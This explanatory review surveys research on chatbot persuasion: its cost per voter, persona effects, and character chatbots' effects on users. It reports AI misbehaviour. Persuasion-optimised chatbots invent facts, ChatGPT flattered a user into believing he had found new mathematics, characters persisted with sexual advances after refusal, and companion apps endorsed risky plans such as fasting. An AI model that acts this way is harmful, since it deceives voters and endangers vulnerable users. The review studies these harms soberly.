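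Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which six or seven (30%) would be inaccurate. The average conversation they tested had about one inaccurate claim.

The false claims seem to be a by-product of supplying more facts. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, an author of both studies, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. He suspects that a chatbot pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts to invent them. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive, but that test was weak because the instruction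 raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

Further training on examples of persuasive conversations made the open models about 5 percentage points more accurate and left their persuasiveness roughly unchanged, so the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy isn't inevitable. But a developer who rewards a chatbot only for changing minds has no reason to expect it to stay accurate. If a false count of empty homes persuaded the renter, she may repeat it long after her opinion of the tax has reverted.

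In all three elections, chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidate made less accurate statements. The difference was about 22 points out of 100 in the United States, 6 in Poland and 3 in Canada. Twelve other models showed the same pattern when Lin and colleagues had them write opening replies arguing for Trump and for Harris. Vargiu and Nai attribute the pattern to imbalances in the models' knowledge. The scoring may also contribute, because the AI fact-checker sometimes penalised opinion as well as error. For example, it gave 0 out of 100 to a passage praising Harris's transparency, partly because the passage was subjective. A politically balanced panel of ordinary people generally agreed with the fact-checker's ratings, so bias in the scoring is unlikely to explain all of the difference in the United States.

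### The price of a persuaded voter

All these experiments paid their participants, who had already agreed to talk to a chatbot when the argument began. Outside an experiment, a distracted voter can close the chat. The experiments also relied on participants' own reports of their opinions and did not check how they voted. Participants gave their second report only minutes after the first, and some may have guessed which answer the researchers were looking for.

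Participants' expectations also matter. According to the paper's supplement, the researchers told the American participants that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and revealed its instructions only afterwards. By contrast, a press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), states that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. People might be more guarded with a chatbot that carries a campaign's logo.

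Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to account for the cost of getting voters to talk to a chatbot. In their first experiment, a chatbot argued that immigrants living in the country illegally should be eligible for the lower college fees that states charge their residents. It raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and 5 points after five weeks. A three-minute video of a teacher making the same case was equally persuasive. In a second experiment on three issues, real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds were at least as persuasive as a newer chatbot. This result counts against the idea that chatbots far outperform advertising, although participants had to watch the advertisements.

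The researchers then calculated:

cost per persuaded voter = cost per contact ÷ share of contacts with a lasting change of opinion

Researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to the chatbot. Each conversation cost $3.68, including running the model. With a lasting effect of five percentage points, that comes to about $74 per persuaded voter. Offering people a dollar to talk reduced this to $53, and recruiting them through a paid survey site reduced it to $48. By the same calculation, video advertising cost $100 per persuaded voter.

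The comparison depends heavily on how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey is assumed to survive in real life. Advertisements work less well when nobody has told viewers to pay attention, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain. The median answer was 14%, but the calculation used the lowest answer, 1%, and applied no reduction to chatbots. With the median answer, an advertisement that costs five cents to show would persuade a voter for about $7, much less than the chatbot. If the chatbot's effect also shrank to 14%, its cost would rise to between roughly $340 and $530. The published figures therefore don't establish that chatbots are cheaper. They also count people who came to support a policy on college fees, which is very different from changing a vote.

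It is also hard to find enough people willing to talk to a chatbot. The advertisement that offered a dollar reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing it to 130 million American adults would persuade about 57,000 of them. They consider this estimate optimistic because a university's name on the advertisement probably helped recruit people.

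These costs apply to a campaign that has to interrupt people. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so a company that changed how its own assistant argued would pay nothing to reach them. It would also cost nothing to reach the users of a popular character on Character.ai, who come back by choice.

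## Does it matter whose voice the chatbot uses?

No published experiment seems to have tested this directly, by having a chatbot make an argument to some people as a named public figure and the same argument to others as itself. Related experiments suggest that a figure's manner of speaking does little to make a chatbot more persuasive, but that people resist a chatbot more when they think it favours the other political party.

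The persona effect is the difference in belief change between two chatbots that make the same arguments, one as a named figure and one as itself:

persona effect = change caused by the chatbot speaking as the figure − change caused by the chatbot speaking as itself

If a chatbot raises support for a tax on vacant homes by 8 points on a 100-point scale when it speaks as itself, and by 10 when it makes the same arguments in a senator's name, the persona effect is the difference, 2 points. If the senator's version raised support by only 5 points, the persona effect would be −3, even though the chatbot would still have persuaded people.

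The effect of a persona is hard to isolate because changing a chatbot's voice can also change its arguments. A model told to speak as a senator usually takes the senator's side, while the same model speaking as an assistant tends to describe both sides. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models instructed to argue for a position shifted opinions substantially, while models that only discussed the topic had no detectable effect. A chatbot speaking as a senator might therefore persuade more people than an ordinary assistant only because it argues for a position. To measure the persona's effect, researchers have to compare it with an assistant that argues equally strongly for the same position.

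### What a name could add

In the early 1950s, the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale studied what makes a message persuasive. They counted the speaker's trustworthiness, perceived intentions and affiliations among the main factors, according to Burtell and Woodside's *Artificial Influence* (2023). Source credibility is how expert and trustworthy the apparent speaker seems to the audience. A renter who can't check a figure for the number of empty homes has some reason to care whether it comes from a housing economist or a footballer.

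Party loyalty can make a speaker persuasive even without expertise. A voter who thinks her party's senators share her values may take a senator's support for a housing tax as a sign that she would support it too if she had time to study it. She doesn't need to follow the argument or think the senator knows much about housing.

People may also agree with figures they like. Michigan State University's *Why consumers connect with AI influencers* reports that people who felt a stronger social connection with an AI influencer were more inclined to buy the products it promoted. The study measured both at the same time, so it can't show that the connection caused the interest in buying. People who already wanted a product may have warmed to the influencer for promoting it.

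A famous name could also draw more people into talking to the chatbot. In the advertising test by Chen and colleagues, very few of the people who saw the offer of a dollar talked to the chatbot. If a celebrity's name doubled that number, the campaign would probably persuade more people, even if the persona made the chatbot no more persuasive. Experiments that pay people to talk to a chatbot can't detect this advantage.

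A name can also make a chatbot less persuasive. A user who detests the senator being imitated may look for flaws in every claim, and one who suspects a fake may wonder who built the chatbot and why. Knowing the chatbot's motive seems to affect users more than knowing that it is an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a label identifying it as AI, though almost everyone remembered the label. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect.

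*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine being contacted by a campaign they disagreed with. Participants judged the contact more harshly when it came from a chatbot rather than a human, and also when its purpose was to persuade them. Imagined conversations are weak evidence about real ones, but the result suggests that a politician's chatbot could put off some voters before it makes any argument.

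### Identical words under different names

Long before chatbots existed, researchers tested the effect of a speaker's name by putting different names on the same text. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Hovland and Weiss gave students articles on subjects such as whether atomic submarines were feasible. The submarine article named the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as its source for some students and the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* for others. Across all the subjects, the net share of readers who moved toward an article's position was 23% for trusted sources and about 7% for distrusted ones. Four weeks later, the difference had disappeared.

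James Druckman's *On the Limits of Framing Effects* (2001) used public figures who were even less alike. He attributed the same statements about government help for the poor to either Colin Powell, the former general, or Jerry Springer, the talk-show host. The statements changed readers' opinions only when they were attributed to Powell. This comes close to measuring the persona effect, but participants read a short printed text instead of having a conversation.

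In Geoffrey Cohen's *Party over Policy* (2003), liberal and conservative students evaluated either a generous or a strict welfare policy. Without further information, they judged it by its content. When Cohen told them which party supported it, which political scientists call a party cue, they largely followed their own party, even when that meant liberals backing the strict policy or conservatives the generous one. They also denied that the party's position had influenced them.

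A later experiment helps separate the effect of a party leader's position from the effect of an argument. In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand showed Americans arguments on 24 policy issues, sometimes along with the opposing position of their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden. The leaders' positions often moved opinion more than the arguments did. But the arguments worked about as well when the leader disagreed with them, as if people added the two influences together.

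If conversations work in the same way, a senator's chatbot would persuade her supporters through both its arguments and her apparent endorsement. How much the endorsement would add is uncertain. Her name may matter less in a conversation than in a single paragraph, because a chatbot can make two dozen claims in nine minutes. But a chatbot that speaks as the senator also reminds the user of her in every reply.

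### A party's language without its label

In the first large test with a language model, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues varied how the model argued but did not tell readers whom it was imitating. In late 2023, they had GPT-4 write short messages for or against three statements: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that American elections are rigged, and that deportation is a good solution to illegal immigration. They published the results in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025).

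GPT-4 wrote some of the messages using the language and beliefs of a committed Democrat or Republican, and others without a role. Political consultants wrote the rest. Each of the 4,955 participants, about half from each party, read either three messages from one kind of author or no messages, then rated how much they agreed with the statements. The table shows how much more persuasive GPT-4 was when it imitated the reader's own party.

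| GPT-4 imitating the reader's party, compared with | Arguing for the statement | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 imitating the other party | 1.7 points more | 0.6 points more |
| GPT-4 with no role | 1.2 points more | 1.3 points less |
| Human consultants | 4.2 points more | 1.1 points more |

Only the 4.2-point advantage over the consultants was statistically significant. All eight consultants were Democrats, and GPT-4 beat them mainly when both argued for right-wing positions, which the consultants may have found hard to defend. On some issues, imitating the reader's party worked better than imitating the other party, by 4.3 points in arguments that elections are rigged and by 3.7 points in arguments against vaccine mandates.

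This evidence is only about partisan style, because the researchers had told GPT-4 not to reveal its party. Readers correctly identified the party only 46% of the time, so most Democrats who read a message in a Democrat's language may not have noticed that it sounded like their own side. Hackenburg and his co-authors warn that an influence campaign could use open party labels and might persuade more people. A current model might also imitate partisans better than GPT-4 did in 2023. Even so, the result counts against the idea that a chatbot becomes much more persuasive just by sounding like someone on the user's side.

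### Chatbots that state their party

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, came closer to measuring the effect of a persona. They had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each choose a political issue and describe their position. GPT-4.1 then replied as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. Party and stance usually go together in real conversations, so the researchers randomised both to separate their effects.

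Compared with participants who talked to an agreeing chatbot from their own party, no group became more moderate or more extreme in its positions. This doesn't settle whether a chatbot's party affects how persuasive it is, because people who talked to a disagreeing chatbot hardly moved towards its position, which left very little persuasion for a party label to increase or reduce.

The conversations did change what participants believed about the parties. On a 100-point scale, people who talked to a chatbot from the other party that agreed with them placed that party's members 11 points closer to their own position than people whose agreeing chatbot came from their own party. They also felt about 4 points warmer towards the other party. These changes occurred even though participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the researchers had assigned its opinion at random, so it contained no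 information about real Democrats or Republicans.

At least four weeks later, one of these differences remained. Participants whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them still placed the party about 4 points further from themselves. This suggests that a chatbot might change what the renter thinks the senator's party supports without changing her opinion of the tax. A chatbot that uses the senator's name could affect her belief about the senator more directly, but the experiment didn't test that.

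*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) also used chatbots that spoke as ordinary members of the other party, and found that they reduced hostility. The chatbot in its control group discussed cats and dogs, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the chatbot's party from the effect of a civil conversation about politics.

Other experiments tested whether it matters if people think they are talking to a human or an AI. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes one in which 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory with the same chatbot, introduced as either an AI or a human expert. The chatbot reduced belief equally either way. Esther Boissin, one of the researchers, concluded that people respond to the content rather than the label. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT change your mind?* also reports little evidence that ChatGPT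 persuaded people because they saw it as an AI.

These results make it less likely that an expert's title alone would make a chatbot's arguments much more persuasive. But they may not apply to a chatbot speaking as a senator, who, unlike an anonymous expert, has a party, a record and admirers.

### When the chatbot seems to favour the other side

The best evidence that identity matters comes from an experiment in which the chatbot kept its own name. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. They instructed ChatGPT, running on GPT-4.1, to try to persuade each person out of one such belief in three rounds of conversation, without inventing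 evidence.

Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw no message about bias. Another quarter read that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Half of this last group also read about political donations or statements by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party (Nancy Pelosi for Republicans, Donald Trump for Democrats). The photographs and donations were real.

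| Message before the conversation | Average fall in the belief (0–4 scale) | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| Training data favours the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with details about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The share of people who gave up the belief entirely fell from 34% with no message to 22% with the strongest one. The general message about bias made no measurable difference, apparently because people minded bias only when it might work against their side.

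DiGiuseppe and Robison then examined the conversations and found that people who had seen the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, but didn't ignore or dismiss the chatbot more often. The warning was no more effective among strong partisans than among weak ones, so a politician's chatbot might meet this resistance from ordinary supporters of the other party as well as the most committed.

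Even the strongest warning left most of the persuasive effect intact. A chatbot that speaks as a senator from the opposing party might lose more of its persuasiveness, because her allegiance is obvious throughout the conversation. Or it might lose less, because people expect a senator's chatbot to be partisan, while a warning about ChatGPT exposes a bias they may not have suspected. No participants read that ChatGPT favoured their own party, so the experiment shows that a link to the opposing party can reduce persuasion, but not whether a link to the user's own party increases it.

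### Trust without persuasion

Many studies treat users' reported trust in a chatbot as a sign of its influence. Two experiments from 2026 show why this is risky. Neither used a chatbot that imitated a named figure, so they provide only indirect evidence about personas.

In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people in Britain and the European Union talk for three minutes with Alex, a chatbot raising money for an invented wildlife charity. Alex was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional, making eight possible personalities. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to give.

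Donations didn't differ significantly across the eight personalities. Pessimistic versions received slightly more than optimistic ones, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. With about 45 people per personality, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences between any two, of roughly 0.6 standard deviations or more, so it can't rule out a modest effect on giving.

Participants rated the pessimistic versions as less trustworthy and less competent, although these versions received at least as much money. Across all the chatbots, each extra point of trust was associated with a donation about €0.97 higher. The charity could not rely on this correlation to increase donations, because making Alex more cheerful would have raised trust and possibly reduced donations. People who already intended to give may have rated Alex more kindly.

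The personalities also changed what Alex said. Rational versions gave statistics and emotional versions told stories, and the instructions allowed every version to invent either. The experiment therefore compared combinations of style and content. In a separate test, 193 people tried to identify Alex's personality, and only 59% correctly said whether it was authoritative or submissive.

*Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (2024) came closer to testing the effect of a fictional identity by comparing a charity chatbot that had a name and life story with one that had neither. The identity made the chatbot seem more human but did not make people more willing to donate.

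Trust and opinion change also diverged in a study of political discussion. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 83 people whether economic growth helps protect the environment. A chatbot then agreed with everything they said, disagreed with everything, or presented both sides.

| Chatbot | Trust (1–7) | Participants whose stated opinion changed |
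|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5.49 | 31% |
| Agreeing | 5.17 | 33% |
| Opposing | 4.56 | 59% |

People trusted the opposing chatbot least, but they changed their opinions most often after talking to it. Eight participants praised its logic and reasoning, while three described it as pushy or rigid. It also had an advantage, because a chatbot that agrees with someone gives them no reason to change their mind. Yet a third of participants changed their answer after talking to the agreeing chatbot, which suggests that many of the changes reflected only uncertainty about an abstract question.

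With fewer than 30 people in each group, the difference in opinion change between the opposing and agreeing chatbots wasn't statistically significant, though the difference between the opposing and balanced ones was. The chatbots also ran on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. The result is still a useful warning about politicians' chatbots. Users might tell a survey that they trust a senator's chatbot more than an ordinary assistant, even if the senator's chatbot changes fewer minds.

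### An experiment that would answer the question

A direct test would vary the chatbot's identity and its argument independently. Participants would first rate their support for a tax on vacant homes, their feelings about a real senator, and how likely they think she is to support the tax. The researchers would then randomly assign each person to a chatbot that speaks as itself or as the senator, and that argues for or against the tax. They could measure the change in support as Hackenburg and colleagues did in their British experiments, by asking the same three questions about the issue before and after each conversation and scoring the answers from 0 to 100.

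The test needs both arguments because mentioning the senator may itself shift opinion. If people know she opposes the tax, her name could move them towards opposing it whatever the chatbot says. The following invented changes in support show how the design separates the effect of her name from the persuasiveness of her arguments.

| | Argues for the tax | Argues against the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks as itself | +8 | −8 |
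| Speaks as the senator | +7 | −13 |

When the chatbot speaks as the senator, its argument for the tax becomes 1 point weaker and its argument against the tax becomes 5 points stronger. On average, her name strengthens the chatbot's argument by 2 points, whichever side it takes. Her known position adds another 3 points to the argument against the tax and subtracts 3 from the argument for it. Researchers who tested only the argument against the tax would report a persona effect of 5 points, and those who tested only the argument for it would report −1.

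Researchers could keep the arguments the same by having one program draft each reply from a fixed list of claims and another rewrite half of the replies in the senator's manner, without adding or removing claims. The conversations would still diverge, because people who dislike the senator would probably argue back more, as the people warned about ChatGPT did, and the chatbot would have to respond. That resistance is part of the persona effect, so the researchers shouldn't remove it. They could add a third chatbot that speaks in the senator's manner under an invented name, to find out whether any difference comes from her reputation or her style.

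The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth finding. For a difference of 2 points, the usual formula is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ difference²

SD is the standard deviation of people's answers. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting an effect that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real one. A standard deviation of 25 is realistic for political questions on a 100-point scale. *The As-If Machine* (2026), for example, reports values between 24 and 30 for questions about opposing a candidate or a politician. Each group then needs 2 × 7.84 × 625 ÷ 4, or about 2,450 people.

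Using people's answers from before the conversation reduces the number of participants needed. If earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, the earlier ones account for 0.8², or 64%, of the variation in the later ones. Only the remaining 36% obscures the effect, so the experiment needs about 880 people per group instead of 2,450 (2,450 × 0.36 ≈ 880). Each group is everyone who talks to one version of the speaker, with half hearing each argument.

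Averaging could still obscure the most important result, which is how the persona effect differs between the senator's admirers and her opponents. If her name added 4 points among admirers and subtracted 4 among opponents, the average effect in an evenly divided sample would be zero. The researchers should therefore recruit equal numbers from both groups and compare the effect in each.

| What the experiment should detect | People needed in total |
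|---|---|
| An average persona effect of 2 points, without using earlier answers | 4,900 |
| The same, using earlier answers | 1,760 |
| A 2-point gap between admirers and opponents, using earlier answers | 7,060 |
| An 8-point gap between admirers and opponents, using earlier answers | 440 |

Detecting a small difference between admirers and opponents would take many more participants than detecting a large one. Both are feasible, since the British experiments had almost 77,000 participants.

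The researchers should question participants again after a month. In the 1951 experiment, the advantage of a trusted source had vanished by then, and the same could happen to the effect of a persona. They should also ask participants what they believe about the senator's position and who they think built the chatbot. A paid experiment can't show how many people would choose to talk to each chatbot, so a separate test could advertise the two under different names and count how many people choose each.

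The main difficulty is ethical. The senator's chatbot would argue against her real position in half of its conversations, and some participants might keep believing that she holds the opposite view even after the researchers corrected them. She could consent to this, or the researchers could choose an issue on which she has taken no position. Using Sherlock Holmes would also avoid the problem, but he has no party or voting record, so the experiment would measure only whether people are more easily persuaded by a clever character they like.

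## How do fictional characters affect the people who talk to them?

People who talk to fictional characters say it comforts them and lets them practise writing and awkward conversations, but they also report guilt, grief and lost sleep. Researchers know much less about how often these things happen, or how far the chatbots cause them. Most studies of Character.ai analyse what users chose to post publicly, and most of the relevant experiments used printed stories, virtual-reality avatars or general assistants rather than character chatbots.

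### What people build

In *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, Lee and Joseph (2025) studied the greetings of 2.1 million characters that users had published on Character.AI. A greeting is the character's opening message, and it is often the main description of the character, because only 4% of the characters had the longer definition that the site allows. Between July 2024 and January 2025, a program visited the creators featured on the home page, then the accounts those creators followed, then the accounts those people followed, and so on, recording up to five characters from each creator. This method, called snowball sampling, finds popular and well-connected creators more easily than isolated ones, and it misses private characters. The analysis also left out very short or non-English greetings.

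About one character in four (25.5%) came from a known fictional world or had some other established fan community. A character counted if its greeting contained a full name, such as "Levi Ackerman", or at least two names from the same source. Accepting any single name raised the share to 53.8%. Both figures are approximate. Two people who checked a small sample by hand linked half of the greetings with no recognised name to a known world, but only 65% of those with a single one-word name.

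Anime and other animated series accounted for 39% of users' interactions with these characters, and video games for 17%. About a tenth involved real people, mostly members of K-pop bands, so chatbots often imitate living people even on a site known for fiction.

Greetings often put the user in a weak position. Lee and Joseph asked two students, who didn't know the purpose of the task, to rate 300 greetings each. The user had less power than the other characters in 43% of their ratings and more in 17%. The students also rated the user as more feminine than the others in 33% of cases and less feminine in 10%. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, found a similar pattern in 2,468 character descriptions, some from the most popular characters and others chosen at random. Many of the romantic descriptions offered a young man with power over the user, who might be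 his assistant. The researchers compare these scenarios to the plots of romantic novels.

Both teams studied what creators wrote, not the conversations that followed, so a user's weak position in the greeting may not last. Alice the Bully, one of the ten most-used characters in Lee and Joseph's collection, opens by bumping into the user on purpose and calling them a dweeb. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026), a study of young users, mentions a 15-year-old who discovered Alice through a YouTube video about putting her in her place. That user probably took the bullying in the first line as an invitation to fight back.

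### Absorption in a story

Psychologists call it "transportation" when a story absorbs a reader's attention, feelings and mental imagery. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock tested its effect on belief in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000). Their participants read a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a girl in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the more they agreed with beliefs the story implied, such as that psychiatric patients need closer supervision. Presenting the story as fact or as fiction made no measurable difference. But the researchers mostly measured absorption instead of assigning it at random, so people who already held such beliefs may have found the story more absorbing.

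A chatbot story differs from a printed one because the user helps to write it. That could deepen absorption, since the characters reply to what the user has just said. But inconsistencies in the story could weaken it. Blake and colleagues quote young users who complain that characters forget the plot, and that a character in a wheelchair gets up and walks. No published experiment seems to have compared people who read a story with people who play through the same story with a chatbot, so it is unknown which is more absorbing, or by how much.

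Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026), in *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, explain how a chatbot might draw users in. They compare it to improvised theatre, where actors accept whatever a partner offers and add to it. Good improvisers also create tension, but a chatbot tends to keep agreeing. The researchers call this "affirmative narration" and argue that chatbots combine it with familiar plots that give the user a flattering part. One of their examples is Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who came to believe during three weeks with ChatGPT that he had invented a new kind of mathematics. When he doubted this because he had not finished high school, the chatbot compared him to Michael Faraday and Leonardo da Vinci. When he asked for practical uses, it told him his discovery could break standard encryption and that he had to warn people.

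Roine and colleagues interpret such plot twists as a way of keeping the user engaged. Transcripts alone can't establish that, because a program that predicts likely text would also tend to turn a story about a lone inventor into a thriller. Their examples are extreme cases that journalists and lawyers had already selected, and most involve ChatGPT rather than a character the user had picked. The mechanism they propose is plausible, but their evidence can't show how often it operates on Character.ai.

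### A relationship that answers back

In 1956 Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described how television hosts who chatted to the camera gave viewers a feeling of friendship. They called this one-sided sense of intimacy with a media figure a parasocial relationship. The host didn't know the viewer existed and couldn't respond. A fan of *Game of Thrones* may feel the same way about Daenerys Targaryen, one of its heroines, but a Daenerys chatbot can respond to the fan and ask, for example, how an exam went.

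Researchers disagree about whether "parasocial" is still the right word for relationships with chatbots. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) review the dispute in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*. Some scholars keep the term because the program has no experiences of its own, so the intimacy is still one-sided. Others think it is too narrow for a system that answers, remembers earlier conversations and changes the course of the exchange. Namvarpour and colleagues propose that three features make a relationship with a chatbot feel mutual. Its replies fit what the user has just said, its memory gives the two of them a shared past, and its stable personality makes it seem like someone in particular. A character in a novel has a stable personality but can't respond to readers or remember them.

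The researchers began with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities and used keywords and a language model to find posts that teenagers had probably written. This left 17,053 short passages from 3,930 posts, which they sorted into themes. One user felt guilty about pursuing somebody at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, although the user knew the chatbot wasn't real. Another had a panic attack on waking to find the site down. A third felt that a companion character had died after an update changed its personality. Some characters had acted upset when users said they would be away for a while, which may help explain the guilt.

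These accounts show that such feelings occur, but not how common they are. The keyword search gave extra weight to posts that mentioned attachment together with distress, or overuse together with attempts to stop, so it would find many troubled users even if they were rare on the site. The model also estimated users' ages from clues such as references to parents and homework. In a check of 1,000 posts, 95% of those it labelled as relevant to teenagers were relevant, but it missed about a quarter of the relevant posts. Since nobody compared these users with similar teenagers who didn't use chatbots, the posts can't show that chatbots caused the users' problems.

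Blake and colleagues found a very different pattern when they spent eight months observing Character.ai's official server on Discord, a chat service. They analysed 4,172 introductions and 148 posts by users under 18. Of the people who gave an age in their introductions, about three-quarters were between 13 and 17. These young users rarely described a lasting bond with one companion. They switched characters as their tastes changed, and one user's favourite was whoever was in the latest show they were watching. The researchers concluded that the users treated the site more like a game or a fan community than a friend.

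The two studies don't necessarily conflict. People who introduce themselves on an official fan server are likely to be enthusiasts, and they may not want to mention a chatbot boyfriend in front of half a million members. People who post on Reddit about being unable to stop are likely to be unhappy. Neither group tells us much about typical users, who probably don't post at all.

### When a role carries over

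On Character.ai, users often play a character too. Live role-players, who act out stories in person, call it "bleed" when a character's feelings or habits carry over into the player's own life. Roine and colleagues point out that organisers of these games have safety procedures to help players step out of a role, and that chatbots have nothing comparable.

Some of the Reddit users in the study by Namvarpour and colleagues described bleed without using the word. One noticed that the characters they often played were affecting how they behaved, and another was uneasy about becoming like their characters. A third sometimes couldn't remember whether an event had happened in real life or in a chat. These are users' own interpretations. Teenagers choose roles that already appeal to them, and their personalities change anyway, so a resemblance between player and character doesn't show which influenced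 the other.

Virtual reality research provides better evidence of cause. In an experiment published in 2009, Nick Yee, Jeremy Bailenson and Nicolas Ducheneaut randomly assigned people bodies of different heights in a virtual world. Those given taller bodies later bargained more aggressively face to face, and because the assignment was random, their existing personalities can't explain the difference. But the group was small, and the bargaining took place only minutes later. The result makes bleed from chatbots more plausible, but it doesn't show that months of playing a mafia boss's girlfriend would change how someone behaves with a real partner.

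Bleed between role-play and real life can be welcome. Namvarpour and colleagues describe a user who tried out different pronouns in a chat, found it less awkward than trying them with a person, and realised that their assigned gender didn't fit. Another practised romantic conversations and then found the courage to tell a crush about their feelings. In Blake and colleagues' study, young people made chatbot copies of themselves, a trio of "fake friends" who exclude the user, and a foster-care agent who stands up for children. The researchers think that users were working through real experiences by replaying them.

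Such rehearsal depends on the chatbot staying in its role, and users in both studies reported that it often didn't. One young user created a foster father to comfort her 16-year-old character, but he kept trying to touch the girl. Others said that characters continued making sexual advances after being told to stop. This is a harmful form of the persona drift described earlier. Namvarpour and colleagues fear that teenagers could learn from it that a refusal is negotiable. They didn't measure whether anyone had, and the users who complained had clearly recognised the behaviour as wrong. Kieserman and colleagues, who also read 2,078 Reddit posts, found that some users complained about too much sexual content and others about too little.

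### Replies to users at risk

Conversations on companion apps are private, so outside researchers rarely see how a character responds to someone in trouble. For *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) had a language model play nine people with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, an eating disorder or the misogynistic beliefs of the "incel" subculture. A clinical psychologist had reviewed the descriptions. Each simulated user first chatted about family, work and hobbies, then raised set topics such as skipping meals or withdrawing from friends.

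The main test used Replika, an app that gives each user a single companion. The researchers then repeated the test on Character.ai with two generic partners, "Boyfriend" and "Arranged Girlfriend". They avoided characters written to be cruel, such as "Toxic Girlfriend", because these would have inflated the results.

Another language model, GPT-5, classified each reply as harmful or not, taking into account the message before it, because reassurance that is kind in one context can be dangerous in another. A reply counted as harmful if it made risky behaviour seem normal, reinforced a harmful belief or otherwise undermined the user's safety.

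| Replies that GPT-5 judged harmful | Replika | Character.ai |
|---|---|---|
| All replies | 15.2% | 35.7% |
| Supportive replies to a user voicing a harmful belief | 13.8% | 34.6% |
| Supportive replies to a user planning or asking to do something risky | 71.8% | 60.3% |

A reply counts as "supportive" if it expresses sympathy, validates the user or echoes what they said. On Character.ai, about a third of the supportive replies to users who voiced a harmful belief, such as that they deserved no help, were harmful. That is close to the rate for all replies, so voicing such a belief doesn't seem to have made a harmful reply more likely. Users who described plans to do something risky got harmful replies much more often.

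The harmful replies were usually warm. When a simulated user with an eating disorder planned to eat nothing the next day, Replika promised to help her keep to the plan. Fewer replies were harmful when the danger was obvious. In two scenarios where a simulated user with depression expressed suicidal thoughts, 0% and 6% of Replika's replies were harmful. When the same users talked about avoiding other people, 47% were harmful, and one reply assured the user that they needed nobody else. Each scenario had only about 32 replies, but the pattern suggests that safeguards respond to explicit signs of crisis and miss the isolation that may come before one.

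The researchers chose scenarios that were likely to go wrong, so the percentages don't measure how often ordinary users receive harmful replies. GPT-5 is also not an especially reliable judge. It agreed with human ratings on 87% of 250 Replika replies, but if about 15% of those replies were harmful, as in the full set, a judge that called every reply harmless would have agreed about 85% of the time. The researchers report no such check for Character.ai, where GPT-5 found far more harm. The test also didn't include well-known fictional characters such as Daenerys or Sherlock Holmes, who might respond differently from a generic boyfriend character.

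### Effects on wellbeing

The most relevant survey is *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), in which Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao and colleagues questioned 1,131 Character.ai users, 244 of whom also shared some of their chats. People who used the site for companionship reported lower wellbeing, particularly if they used it heavily, confided a lot in the characters and had little support from other people. But people with smaller social networks were more likely to seek companionship there. Because the survey was done at a single point in time, it can't show whether loneliness leads people to chatbots, chatbots make people lonelier, or both.

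The association may also differ between users. Lee and Joseph summarise a 2024 survey by Auren Liu, Pat Pataranutaporn and Pattie Maes in which longer sessions were linked to more loneliness among people who strongly wanted human friends, but to less loneliness among people who wanted them less strongly.

Experiments have found short-term benefits. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned people to different activities and found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another study, the companion reduced loneliness over a week of use, though a week is too short to show whether people begin to see less of their friends.

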